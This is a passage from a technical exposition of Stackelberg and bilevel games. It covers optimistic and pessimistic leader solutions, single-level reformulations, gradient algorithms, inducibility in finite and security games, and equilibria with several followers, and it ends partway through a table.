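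Allowing the follower a tolerance of ε also stabilizes the values. In the game with L = x + y, adding y/n to the follower's cost changes it by at most 2/n over the range of y. Once n exceeds 2/ε, every reply is within the tolerance, and the pessimist's approximate value stays at 0. Tolerance stabilizes the optimist's value in the other game in the same way, but the fix is less convincing there, since it assumes that a follower who could save 1/n by choosing y = 0 will choose y = 1 because the leader prefers it.

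### Lower Stackelberg equilibria

Another remedy is to change the definition of a solution. A lower Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair (x,y) in which y is a best reply to x and L(x,y) ≤ V_p. Loridan and Morgan introduced this concept, and Stephan Dempe independently used the same condition in work on algorithms for the optimistic problem. An optimistic solution paired with its favourable reply satisfies the condition, so lower Stackelberg equilibria exist whenever optimistic solutions do. Any pessimistic solution paired with any best reply also satisfies it.

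Lower Stackelberg equilibria are also stable: if (x_n,y_n) is a lower Stackelberg equilibrium of the n-th perturbed game and these pairs converge, their limit is a lower Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game. The proof by Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan needs the follower's choices to stay in one compact set, the players' feasible sets to converge suitably, and the costs to converge continuously. Upper semicontinuity then makes the limit reply a best reply. The pessimistic values of the perturbed games are at most V_p in the limit, so the leader's cost at the limit pair is also at most V_p. Limits of pessimistic or optimistic equilibria are therefore lower Stackelberg equilibria, even when they are no longer pessimistic or optimistic equilibria.

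With one follower, the same condition characterises subgame perfect outcomes. A practitioner who solves a sequence of slightly altered games and takes the limit therefore gets an outcome that rational players could reach, but it may be neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic one.

The condition is more restrictive in some games than in others. In the game with L = −x + y, the only lower Stackelberg equilibrium is x = 0 with the reply −1. The leader can bring L as close to −1 as it likes by moving slightly left of 0, so it would not accept any other reply at 0. But Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan also give a game in which x lies between 0 and 2, y lies between −1 and 1, L(x,y) = −x − y, and the follower is indifferent up to x = 1 and prefers −1 beyond it. The pessimist plays 2 and the optimist plays 1. Every decision from 0 to 1 belongs to some lower Stackelberg equilibrium, as does 2. The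 optimist's decision with the unfavourable reply, (1,−1), is not a lower Stackelberg equilibrium, because L(1,−1) = 0 is greater than V_p = −1.

Much of the concept's stability therefore comes from its being permissive. The theorem rules out only the sudden appearance of new equilibria. A slight change to the costs can still remove all but one member of a large set of equilibria, as adding y/n does in the games above. Approximate solutions are more useful for a leader who has to pick a decision.

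### Writing the optimistic problem on one level

Finite games with one follower reduce to linear programs, but with several followers the pessimistic problem can be very hard. With one follower and continuous choices, the usual approach is to replace the follower's problem with conditions a solver can handle.

Suppose the follower's feasible replies are those with g(x,y) ≤ 0, where g has several components, and suppose f and every component of g are convex in y. Suppose also that a constraint qualification holds, a regularity condition on g that excludes certain degenerate constraints. Then y is a best reply to x exactly when there are multipliers u that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions:

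∇_y f(x,y) + ∇_y g(x,y)ᵀu = 0,  g(x,y) ≤ 0,  u ≥ 0,  u·g(x,y) = 0

Convexity makes the conditions sufficient, and the constraint qualification makes them necessary. The optimistic leader can therefore solve a single-level problem, minimising L(x,y) over x, y and u together, subject to these conditions.

The combined problem includes the complementarity condition u·g(x,y) = 0, which requires each constraint either to bind or to have a zero multiplier. This condition makes the feasible set hard to work with and causes the standard constraint qualifications that solvers rely on to fail. The combined problem is still an ordinary optimisation problem, in which all variables are chosen to optimise a single objective.

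The pessimistic problem has three levels. The follower minimises f, an imagined adversary maximises L over the follower's best replies, and the leader minimises the result. Replacing the follower's problem with its KKT conditions removes only the bottom level. The leader must still minimise over x the maximum over y and u, where the feasible set for y and u depends on x.

Bo Zeng found a way to make the middle level easier to describe. Let the leader also choose a benchmark reply z, and let the adversary choose any y that the follower likes at least as much as z:

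L_p(x) = min over z of max { L(x,y) : f(x,y) ≤ f(x,z) }

A poor benchmark gives the adversary more replies to choose from, so the leader does best with a benchmark that is a best reply. The adversary must then choose from S(x). The formula no longer contains the follower's minimum, but it is still a minimum over a maximum.

### A single-level form of the pessimistic problem

Stein and Zemkoho turn the adversary's maximum into a minimum. For a concave function maximised under convex constraints, Wolfe duality supplies a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Once the adversary's problem is a minimisation, it merges with the leader's. With w as the multiplier on the constraint f(x,y) ≤ f(x,z), and leaving out equality constraints, the result is to minimise

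L(x,y) − u·g(x,y) − w[f(x,y) − f(x,z)]

over x, y, z, u and w, subject to x in X, g(x,z) ≤ 0, u ≥ 0, w ≥ 0 and

∇_y L(x,y) − ∇_y g(x,y)ᵀu − w∇_y f(x,y) = 0

There is no complementarity condition, and the follower's minimum cost appears nowhere.

Stein and Zemkoho assume that f and g are convex in y, that for every x some best reply is worst for the leader, and that a weak constraint qualification holds on the reply set at these worst replies. Their most restrictive assumption is that L is concave in y. This holds if the leader's cost is linear in the reply, as in the duopoly, but fails if the leader wants the reply to hit a target, as with L(x,y) = (y − 1)². Under these assumptions, x solves the pessimistic problem if and only if it is part of a global solution of the new one. For local solutions the equivalence is weaker, and going from the new problem back to the pessimistic one requires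 further continuity conditions.

The reformulation has no solution when the original problem has none. In the reformulated game with L = −x + y, the leader can take a small negative x with z = −1, u = 0 and w = 1/|x|, which gives the objective value |x| − 1, equal to L_p(x). As x approaches 0, this value approaches −1, but w grows without limit, so the sequence has no limit point in the feasible set. Stein and Zemkoho find the same behaviour in their own example with ξ between −1 and 0.

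They prove that standard constraint qualifications can hold for the new problem, which gives the usual first-order optimality conditions. They also prove that the standard second-order condition for a strict local minimum fails at every KKT point, so methods that use second derivatives, such as Newton's, may perform poorly. If all costs and constraints are linear in x and y together, the problem becomes a nonconvex quadratic program.

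Stein and Zemkoho ran a global search with local refinement on six small problems from the literature with known solutions. The new form and a shorter version for problems linear in y found all six solutions, in an average of 1.06 and 0.53 seconds respectively. With the same search, two older reformulations with complementarity conditions succeeded on four and three of the six. Of the problems they could handle, one specialised algorithm solved two out of two and another solved three out of four. Stein and Zemkoho conclude that, when a pessimistic solution exists, finding it need not be harder than finding an optimistic one. The duality argument makes that plausible for leaders with concave costs. The tests add little support because they cover only six small problems, all linear in the follower's variable. The search also can't certify that a point is globally optimal.

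### Gradient methods for larger problems

Machine learning problems can have thousands of variables, and the preferred methods for them use only first derivatives. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (Cao, Zeng and Zhang, 2025) starts from Zeng's benchmark formula. It replaces the constraint f(x,y) ≤ f(x,z) with a penalty ρ[f(x,y) − f(x,z)], subtracted from L, and adds small quadratic terms with weight σ. The inner problem then has a unique solution, and its value is a differentiable function of x that approximates L_p(x). Each iteration takes one ascent step in y and one descent step in each of z and x, while ρ grows and σ shrinks. The algorithm is called "single-loop" because it never solves an inner problem to the end.

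The 2025 version requires L to be strongly concave in y, so it excludes linear costs. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds another quadratic term, so it only needs L to be concave in y. Both versions assume that f is convex in y and that the gradients are Lipschitz continuous, meaning they change at a bounded rate.

The 2025 paper proves that the minimum values of the smoothed problems converge to V_p if X or Y is bounded. For the decisions to converge to a pessimistic solution, both papers also assume that L_p is lower semicontinuous. This assumption fails in the game with L = −x + y, where the minimiser of the smoothed problem lies near x = −1/ρ and moves towards 0 as ρ grows. Each point on the way is a good decision, with L_p about −1 + 1/ρ, but the limit is bad, with L_p = 1, as with the approximate solutions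 above. A user of these methods should therefore work out the follower's replies at the final x and not assume that a converged run has found a solution.

The 2026 paper also gives convergence rates for the smoothed problem. The smallest squared value of a gradient measure over K steps falls at a rate that can be made close to 1/K by the choice of step sizes. When only random samples of the costs are available, the rate is at best close to 1/√K. For the original problem, Cao and colleagues prove that some of the iterates approach a point satisfying a first-order necessary condition, assuming that S is lower semicontinuous there and several regularity conditions hold. Such a point need not be a global solution.

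In the first test, both players control 100 or 1,000 variables and the pessimistic solution is known. The algorithm found the leader's solution with a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁰ in under two seconds at both sizes. Two other gradient methods stayed at errors of about 0.1. Two relaxation methods did well with 100 variables but took 26 and 108 seconds, and with 1,000 they reached the 400-second time limit with errors of about 0.5. The follower has many best replies in this game, but they form a flat slice of a cube that moves smoothly as x changes. Because no best reply disappears suddenly, the test avoids the main difficulty that sets pessimistic problems apart.

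Another test treats a spam filter as the leader and a spammer who rewrites messages as the follower. Cao and colleagues trained filters on 500 emails from one of four collections and tested them on all four. Their pessimistic filter's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher than an ordinary filter's in all eight combinations of training collection and loss function. The comparison included no optimistic filter, so the gain may come from modelling the spammer at all rather than from assuming that the spammer breaks ties against the filter.

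The last test is a sharper check of whether the pessimistic method's advantage comes from how it handles ties. A model predicts demand, a firm picks a production quantity that is optimal for the prediction, and any quantity within τ units of predicted demand is equally good. The pessimistic method had the lowest average loss at all five values of τ. At τ = 0 the firm has only one optimal quantity, so the two assumptions coincide, but the method beat its best rival by about 8 per cent (1,566 against 1,706). At τ = 20, where the range of ties is widest, its lead was about 2 per cent (1,535 against 1,567), well within the variation between runs. If the advantage came from handling ties, the lead should have grown with τ.

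## One follower: when the leader can secure the favourable reply

The optimistic assumption can be defended without relying on the follower's goodwill. If the leader's best commitment leaves the follower indifferent, the leader can change it slightly so that the follower strictly prefers the reply the leader wants. The leader loses almost no payoff by doing this, so the optimistic value is close to what it can secure even from an unhelpful follower. This argument almost always works in finite games with one follower, but it depends on a condition that can fail, and it supports the optimistic value better than it supports the optimistic decision.

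Most of the literature on this defence concerns games in which players maximise payoffs, so from here on higher numbers are better. Let u(x,y) be the leader's payoff and v(x,y) the follower's. The optimistic value V_o is now the highest payoff the leader can reach if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. The pessimistic value V_p is the highest payoff the leader can reach or approach if the follower breaks ties against the leader, so V_p ≤ V_o.

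### A small concession

A shop buys a good for 6 and commits to a selling price. A rival sells the same good for 10, and a buyer who wants one unit buys from the cheaper seller. At a price of 10 the buyer is indifferent, so an optimistic shop charges 10 and expects a profit of 4, while a pessimistic shop expects to sell nothing at that price. At 9.99 the buyer strictly prefers the shop, which earns 3.99. If the shop can undercut by arbitrarily small amounts, its profit can get as close to 4 as it likes. The optimistic and pessimistic values are then both 4, although the pessimistic shop can only approach that profit.

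*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) makes the same argument for a defender who assigns guards and an attacker who studies the assignment. The optimistic assumption looks especially odd there, because the attacker would have to know the defender's payoffs to break ties in the defender's favour. But if the defender shifts its guards slightly so that the attacker strictly prefers one target, the attacker needs to know only the guards' pattern and its own payoffs.

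The shop example relies on four assumptions. The shop must be able to cut its price by as little as it likes. If it had to charge whole euros, it would charge 9 and earn 3, a quarter less than the optimistic value. Its profit must change gradually with the price, so that a small price cut causes only a small loss. Some price near 10 must make the buyer strictly prefer the shop, whereas in the duopoly with the public buyer, firm 2 is indifferent whatever the leader does. The shop must also know the price at which the buyer is indifferent, because if the rival charges 9.98, the shop sells nothing at 9.99.

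Two of these premises hold automatically when the leader can randomise. The leader can adjust probabilities by any amount, and its expected payoff from a given reply is a weighted average that changes linearly with the probabilities. The favourable reply must still be strictly best under some nearby commitment, and the leader must know the follower's payoffs well enough to find that commitment.

### The inspection game

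The best-known example is an inspection game that von Stengel and Zamir (2004) discuss in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*. An inspector decides whether to inspect a firm, and the firm decides whether to comply with an agreement or cheat. Each cell lists the inspector's payoff first.

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| Inspector inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |

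If both choose at the same time, the game has only one Nash equilibrium. In it, the inspector inspects with probability 1/10, the firm cheats with probability 1/5, and the inspector's expected payoff is −2.

Now suppose the inspector commits to an inspection probability p that the firm can observe. Cheating gives the firm an expected payoff of 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p, and complying gives it 0, so it cheats if p < 1/10, complies if p > 1/10, and is indifferent if p = 1/10. The optimistic inspector chooses p = 1/10, expects the firm to comply, and has an expected payoff of −1/10. If the firm cheated instead, the inspector's expected payoff would be −9.6. The inspector can avoid that risk by choosing p = 0.11. Cheating then gives the firm an expected payoff of −1, so it complies, and the inspector's expected payoff is −0.11.

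The inspector inspects no more often at p = 1/10 than in the simultaneous game, so the whole improvement from −2 to −1/10 comes from the firm's behaviour. Without commitment, the firm couldn't be expected to always comply, because the inspector would stop inspecting if it did.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) introduces the inducibility gap, which measures how strongly a leader can steer its follower. It is the largest number Δ such that, for every reply, some commitment makes the follower prefer that reply to each alternative by at least Δ. In the inspection game, the follower prefers complying by 90 when the leader always inspects and prefers cheating by 10 when the leader never inspects, so the gap is 10.

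If Δ is positive, the leader's loss from a concession is easy to bound. Suppose reply j is a best reply to x, and commitment x^j makes the follower prefer j by Δ. If the leader plays x with weight 1 − α and x^j with weight α, the follower prefers j by at least αΔ, and the leader's payoff falls by at most α times the range of its payoffs. The inspector loses less than this bound allows, since each unit of margin lowers its payoff by only 0.01.

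### The interval of equilibrium payoffs

For any pure reply j, the best-reply region X(j) is the set of commitments to which j is a best reply. In the inspection game, the region for complying runs from p = 1/10 to p = 1, and the region for cheating runs from p = 0 to p = 1/10. Finitely many linear inequalities define each region, and together the regions cover all the leader's commitments.

A reply is inducible if some commitment makes it the follower's unique best reply. Its region must then have an interior, meaning that it contains some commitment and every commitment sufficiently close to it. Conversely, a reply whose region has an interior is inducible unless another reply gives the follower the same payoff against every commitment, since the leader then cannot make the follower prefer one to the other.

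Von Stengel and Zamir proved that the payoffs a leader can receive in subgame perfect equilibria form an interval. They write it as [L,H], but L already denotes the leader's cost, and the two ends are just the pessimistic and optimistic values. If no two replies are identical for the follower, then

V_o = max over all replies j of max { u(x,j) : x in X(j) }

V_p = max over inducible replies j of max { u(x,j) : x in X(j) }

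If several replies give the follower identical payoffs whatever the leader plays, the formula for V_p treats them as one reply and uses the leader's worst payoff among them.

The formula for V_o restates its definition, but the formula for V_p needs an argument in each direction. Suppose j is inducible and x is any commitment in X(j). Mixing x with a little of the commitment that makes j uniquely best gives a commitment close to x at which the follower must choose j, so the leader can get as close to u(x,j) as it likes. Conversely, the regions of inducible replies cover every commitment, because the remaining regions are too thin to fill a gap. At any x, some inducible reply is therefore among the follower's best replies, and a hostile follower can choose it, so the leader's worst case at x is no higher than the right-hand side of the formula.

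Every leader payoff between the pessimistic and optimistic values also occurs in some equilibrium, as in the characterisation by Caruso, Ceparano and Quartieri. At the optimistic commitment, the follower can produce any of these payoffs by randomising between the replies that are worst and best for the leader.

In *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016) interpret the lower end as the leader's safety level, the payoff the leader can guarantee by inducing a suitable reply.

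V_p and V_o coincide in generic games, meaning all games except a set that has probability zero when payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. So in most finite games the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic value, even if the follower breaks every tie against it. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, also analyse nongeneric games and find that the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as those in the simultaneous game. This holds for the upper end because the leader can commit to its strategy from any Nash equilibrium, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best reply to it. With three or more players, the comparison can fail.

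### A reply that is best at only one commitment

The defence fails when the reply the leader wants has a best-reply region with no interior. In the following game, the leader plays T or B, the follower chooses left, middle or right, and the leader's payoff is again listed first. The interval is [5,9].

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 4, 2 | 9, 1 | 3, 0 |
| B | 6, 0 | 9, 1 | 3, 2 |

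If the leader plays B with probability p, the follower gets 2(1 − p) from left, 1 from middle and 2p from right. Left is uniquely best when p is below 1/2, and right is uniquely best when p is above 1/2. All three replies tie at p = 1/2, the only point where middle is a best reply. An optimistic leader plays p = 1/2 and expects a payoff of 9. The leader cannot make the follower strictly prefer middle, because any change in p from 1/2 makes either left or right more attractive.

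The leader can secure the most by getting the follower to choose left, which gives the leader 4 + 2p. This payoff approaches 5 as p rises towards 1/2. At p = 1/2, a hostile follower would choose right and leave the leader with 3, so a careful leader plays something like p = 0.49 and gets 4.98.

Such a game is nongeneric, but it still matters because games close to it can have very different values. If the follower's payoff from middle is 1.01 instead of 1, middle is strictly best for p between 0.495 and 0.505, and both values are 9. If the payoff is 0.99, middle is never a best reply, and both values are 5. The theorem guarantees that the two values are equal in almost every nearby game, but a leader who knows the follower's payoffs only to within a few hundredths can't tell whether both are 9 or both are 5.

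### The optimal commitment usually sits on a tie

Even when V_o and V_p are equal, the optimistic solution may be a poor commitment for the leader. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply to it that gives the leader less. They prove that if both players' payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique, and it is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

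The proof is mostly geometric. Within a best-reply region, the leader's payoff is linear, so it is highest at a corner. If the leader randomises at a corner, that corner must lie on the border with another reply's region, since otherwise the leader could move a little in either direction and stay within the region. The follower is therefore indifferent between two replies there, and the leader's payoffs from them are equal only by coincidence. In the inspection game, the corner is p = 1/10 and the selection gap there is 9.5.

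Bulinski and his co-authors also show that the gap is rarely negligible. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, the probability that the optimum is mixed and has a gap no larger than Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W.

Leonardos and Melolidakis had already shown that if a pure commitment is optimal in a nondegenerate game, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best response. So if committing can give the leader more than every Nash equilibrium, the optimal commitment must be randomised. Together, the two results mean that in almost every game where this holds, the optimal commitment leaves the follower with a tie that could hurt the leader. The leader should therefore play a commitment near the optimum, at a distance that depends on how precisely the follower optimises.

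### When the favourable reply is a mixture

The interval theorem assumes that players care only about expected payoffs, so its argument holds whether or not the follower can randomise. A mixed best reply combines pure replies that are each optimal, and the leader does at least as well with one of them as with the mixture. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies risk-averse players, for whom the follower's ability to randomise does matter.

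In one of Sinha's examples, there are two equally likely states, and neither player knows which one holds. The leader and the follower each choose between two actions, a and b. In either state, the follower gets 1 for matching the leader's action and 0 otherwise. The leader's payoff depends only on the follower's action and the state. If the follower picks a, the leader gets 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. If the follower picks b, the leader gets 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The model averages over the players' randomisation within each state, so a follower who mixes the two actions evenly gives the leader 1/2 in both states. A risk-averse leader prefers this to a gamble between 0 and 1.

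The follower is willing to mix evenly only if the leader plays each of its actions with probability 1/2. Any other commitment makes one pure action strictly better for the follower, so no nearby commitment induces the even mixture or anything close to it. Sinha uses the entropic utility, −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)], where X is the random reward and a larger θ means more aversion to risk. With θ = 1, the leader gets 0.5 from the even mixture and about 0.38 from either pure reply, so the mixture is the favourable reply.

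Changing the follower's attitude to risk does not help in this game, because at the tie the follower gets the same reward in both states whatever it does. In another example the follower's rewards differ between the states, but the follower values them by their mean minus a penalty for falling short of it. The follower is indifferent between a reward that is 3/4 or 1/4 with equal chances, a certain 3/8, and any mixture of the two, so it has no reason to pick the one the leader wants.

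Sinha gives two conditions that together rule out both problems. First, averaging two rewards must give the follower strictly more utility than the average of their separate utilities, unless the rewards differ by a constant. Second, no two different mixes of the follower's competing replies may give the same reward in every state. The follower then has a single best reply that changes continuously with the leader's commitment, so the optimistic assumption is not needed to break ties. The entropic utility satisfies the first condition, but the second also depends on the payoffs.

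Sinha proves that even approximating an equilibrium in these games is NP-hard, so no algorithm is likely to do it efficiently on all large instances. Computing the leader's commitment is much easier when the players care only about expected payoffs.

### One linear program per reply

The standard method, which Sinha and others trace to work by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm in 2006, takes the follower's replies one at a time. For each reply j, it looks for the commitment that is best for the leader among those to which j is a best reply:

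maximise Σ_i x_i u(i,j)

subject to Σ_i x_i v(i,j) ≥ Σ_i x_i v(i,k) for every reply k, x_i ≥ 0, and Σ_i x_i = 1

Here x_i is the probability of the leader's action i. The objective and the constraints are linear in x, so a standard solver handles each program quickly. The program for j has no solution if j is never a best reply. V_o is the highest optimal value among the programs that have solutions, because the program for j has the follower play j even when another reply ties with it.

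Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, show how to merge all of these into one linear program. Its variables are the probabilities of each pair of actions (i,j), as if a mediator drew a pair and told the follower which reply to make. The only constraints are that the follower never gains by disobeying. A correlated equilibrium also requires that the leader never gain by disobeying. The leader's optimal value from committing is therefore at least its payoff in any correlated equilibrium.

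To compute the pessimistic value, the leader first needs to find out which replies are inducible. For each reply j, one more linear program finds the commitment that maximises the margin t by which the follower prefers j to its next best alternative, and j is inducible if and only if the largest t is positive. Solving the original programs for only the inducible replies then gives V_p.

In the game with interval [5,9], the largest margins are 1 for left, 0 for middle and 1 for right, and the original programs give the leader 5, 9 and 3 respectively. The maximum of all three values is V_o = 9, and dropping middle, whose margin is 0, gives V_p = 5. The program for left returns p = 1/2, where left ties with another reply, so the leader should mix in a little of the commitment that makes left strictly best. Playing T with an extra weight of α gives the leader 5 − α and makes the follower prefer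 left by at least α.

Coniglio and colleagues observe that, with one follower, linear programming solves both the optimistic and pessimistic versions in polynomial time. The pessimistic version takes little extra computation, since checking whether the leader can induce each reply only about doubles the number of linear programs.

### Patrols that the defender cannot freely adjust

The argument from small perturbations has had the most practical influence in security games. A defender has limited resources, such as patrols, and chooses the probability of covering each target. An attacker observes these probabilities and chooses one target. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts an attacker who strikes it. Korzhyk and colleagues describe two systems built on this model: ARMOR, which helps police at Los Angeles airport place checkpoints and dog units, and IRIS, which assigns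 federal air marshals to flights.

Ties are normal in these games. If the attacker strictly preferred one target, the defender could usually do better by moving some protection to it from targets that no one would attack, until another target became equally attractive. The optimistic assumption that the attacker picks the tied target the defender prefers is easy to justify, because the defender can cover that target slightly less often and make the attacker strictly prefer it.

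This works if the defender can reduce coverage of one target without affecting the others. In the airport game it can, because each resource covers a single target. An air marshal, however, flies a tour that returns to its starting point, and cannot protect the outbound flight while skipping the return. A set of targets that one resource can cover together is called a schedule. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) proves that this approach works whenever every subset of a schedule is also a schedule, so that a patrol can skip any stop, and the favourable target has some coverage to remove. If patrols cannot skip stops, it can fail.

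Their main example has four targets and one patrol. With no scheduling constraints, the optimal plan covers the second target with probability 1/5 and each of the others with probability 4/15. The attacker is then indifferent among all four targets, and covering the second slightly less often makes it the attacker's unique best choice.

Now suppose the patrol has to follow one of four fixed schedules. In the optimistic solution, the defender uses the first three with probability 1/3 each and the attacker chooses the second target, which gives the defender −1/3. But no nearby plan makes the attacker strictly prefer that target. If the defender uses the first schedule less, the first target becomes more attractive than the second, and any other small change sends the attacker to the third or fourth. The best payoff that nearby plans can secure is −2/3. The defender can do better by using the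 first and fourth schedules about half the time each. If it uses the first slightly less than half the time, the attacker strictly prefers the first target, and the defender's payoff is just below −1/2.

Guo and colleagues turn this comparison into a solution concept. They define the utility guarantee of a commitment x as the best worst-case payoff the defender can secure with commitments arbitrarily close to x. An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment with the highest guarantee, paired with the reply that achieves it. This guarantee equals V_p, which is −1/2 in the example. An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium always exists, even when no commitment attains V_p, because the definition lets the defender play near x instead of at x.

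The optimistic solution's guarantee can fall much further below the best possible one than in this example. In another game from the same authors, it is 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of schedules, while the best guarantee stays at 1/2.

### Why the constraints are not the whole explanation

Another example shows why the leader could not secure the favourable target. In it, one patrol covers either the first three targets together or the fourth alone.

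| Target | Attacker succeeds | Attacker is stopped | Defender, if the attack succeeds | Defender, if it stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

If the patrol covers the first three targets with probability c, the attacker's expected payoffs from the four targets are 1 − 2c, 2 − 4c, 3 − 6c and 12c − 8. At c = 1/2 the first three are all 0, and the fourth is −2. An optimistic defender plays c = 1/2 and expects an attack on target 2, for an expected payoff of 50. But the attacker strictly prefers target 3 if c is slightly below 1/2 and target 1 if it is slightly above, and in both cases the defender gets about 0. The defender can secure at most about 8.8, by playing c just above 9/14, where the attacker prefers target 4.

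Target 2 is in the same position as the middle reply in the game with interval [5,9]. The attacker's payoff lines for the first three targets cross at one point only because the attacker's gain and loss are equal at each of them. If a successful attack on target 2 were worth 2.01 to the attacker, target 2 would be the attacker's unique best reply for c between about 0.4975 and 0.5025, and the defender could secure roughly 50. If it were worth 1.99, target 2 would never be a best reply.

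The same reasoning applies to any set of schedules. If the attacker's two payoffs at a target both rise by some amount, the largest margin by which the defender can make the attacker prefer that target rises by the same amount, so the margin is exactly zero for only one such increase. If the attacker's payoffs were drawn from a continuous distribution, every target would therefore be either inducible or never a best reply, and V_o would equal V_p whatever the schedules. Scheduling constraints keep the defender from securing the optimistic value only when there is a coincidence in the attacker's payoffs that the constraints stop the defender from getting around.

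The problem still matters. With a payoff of 2.01, the defender has to keep its strategy within a range half a percentage point wide, and an error of 0.02 in its estimate of the attacker's payoff would eliminate that range.

### How often it happened in simulated games

Guo and colleagues also generated random games. The attacker's and defender's rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 5 and their penalties whole numbers from −5 to 0, and each schedule covered a fixed number of randomly chosen targets. In games with 100 targets and one patrol, only 15 to 30 per cent of the targets were inducible.

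They then listed results for ten settings, with 50 games in each. The settings had 400 to 800 targets, three or five patrols, and 18 to 30 schedules. For each game, they checked whether the optimistic value exceeded the guarantee of the optimistic plan, and whether another plan had a higher guarantee.

| | Range over the ten settings | All 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic value overstated | 18 to 38% | 25.4% |
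| Another plan had a higher guarantee | 4 to 14% | 7.6% |

The optimistic value is overstated whenever another plan has a higher guarantee, so the 38 games in the bottom row are among the 127 in the top row. In the other 89, the defender was still right to play a plan close to the optimistic one, but would have got less than it expected. The 38 games matter to an agency that only wants to know where to send its patrols, while all 127 matter if it uses the model to decide how many patrols to pay for, one of the uses that concern Guo and colleagues.

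With 50 games per setting, the differences between settings could easily be due to chance. The listed settings are also only some of those the researchers tried, though they report finding both problems in almost all of them.

The simulations show that the failure doesn't need a specially constructed game, but they can't show how often it affects a deployed system, because the random games differ from real ones. The random games use whole numbers on a short scale, so payoffs often coincide. For example, any two given targets have the same reward for a successful attack with probability 1/6. Analysts who score real targets on a coarse scale would create the same coincidences, but the real attacker might strictly prefer one of the targets that tie in the model. Real schedules also follow geography and timetables, while the simulated ones are random sets of targets. For a system like the one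 at Los Angeles airport, where each resource covers one target, the theorem on skipping stops rules out the problem for any target with some coverage, whatever the payoffs. The air marshals' tours do not meet that condition, so the problem could arise there, but the simulated percentages do not estimate how often.

An agency can check its own case by computing the optimistic and inducible values for its actual schedules and its best estimates of the payoffs. Guo and colleagues found that the inducible solution took about as long to compute as the optimistic one on games with up to 400 targets. The margins also matter, because the calculation counts a target with a largest margin of 0.005 as inducible, but the agency could rely on that only if it knew the attacker's payoffs to within 0.005.

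## Several followers: choosing among their Nash equilibria

With one indifferent follower, a leader can usually get the reply it wants by making a small concession. This rarely works with several followers. In a Nash equilibrium, each follower usually strictly prefers its action, given the others' actions, and a small change in the leader's commitment does not change that preference. The leader may face several such equilibria with very different payoffs. Players maximise payoffs in this section, except where the text switches to costs.

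### Two problems over the equilibrium set

Let y = (y_1, …, y_n) list the replies of n followers, let v_i(x,y) be the payoff of follower i, and let u(x,y) be the leader's payoff. The equilibrium set E(x) now takes the place of the reply set S(x):

V_o = sup over x of sup { u(x,y) : y in E(x) }

V_p = sup over x of inf { u(x,y) : y in E(x) }

In both problems the leader considers only decisions x for which E(x) is not empty. A single follower in a finite game always has a best reply, but two followers who cannot randomise may have no equilibrium, for example if one wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. Coniglio and colleagues show that this is rarely an obstacle in large games with random payoffs. For any one action of the leader, the probability that the followers have an equilibrium in pure strategies approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as the number of actions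 grows. When the leader has many actions, at least one of them therefore almost certainly leaves the followers with an equilibrium.

*Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* (Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya, 2026) extends the existence results for one follower to several followers with continuous choices. With compact choice sets and continuous payoffs, limits of equilibria are equilibria, so an optimistic solution exists as long as the followers have equilibria. The pessimistic problem also requires E to be lower semicontinuous at the limiting decision.

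### Why a small concession is not enough

An equilibrium is strict if every follower would lose by changing its reply alone. Suppose each would lose at least δ. If a new commitment by the leader shifts every follower's payoffs by less than δ/2, the loss from changing a reply shrinks by less than δ, so every follower still prefers its equilibrium reply.

The two cost-minimising hauliers from the first section are in this position. Each pays 1 if both use the northern depot, 2 if both use the southern one and 5 if they split up, and the city wants them in the south. Both equilibria survive a toll of up to 4 on the northern depot, so the city can be sure of getting its way only with a higher one. Each firm then prefers the south whatever the other does, which eliminates the northern equilibrium. The city never collects the toll, because nobody goes north, but it needs the power to set one that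 high.

The same argument applies to small changes in the game itself. With one follower, almost any small change to the payoffs closes the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values, but with several followers the gap can persist in every nearby game.

As with one follower, coincidences can also cause a gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values. In a family of games that Coniglio and colleagues construct, the leader plays its second action with probability ρ. One follower equilibrium exists for every ρ and gives the leader 1 + ρ(μ − 1), where μ > 1. Another exists only at ρ = 1/2 and gives the leader 2μ. With μ = 100, an optimistic leader plays ρ = 1/2 and expects 200, but if ρ is slightly off, it gets only about 50. A pessimistic leader plays ρ = 1 and gets 100. The gap grows without limit as μ grows.

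### An optimist who loses 200

Li and colleagues use a game in which one leader and two followers each choose 0 or 1. The followers always receive the same payoff, and the leader's payoff is the negative of the followers' total payoff.

| Leader's action | Both followers play 0 | Both followers play 1 | Followers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 each, leader −4 | 3 each, leader −6 | 0 for everyone |
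| 1 | 1 each, leader −2 | 100 each, leader −200 | 0 for everyone |

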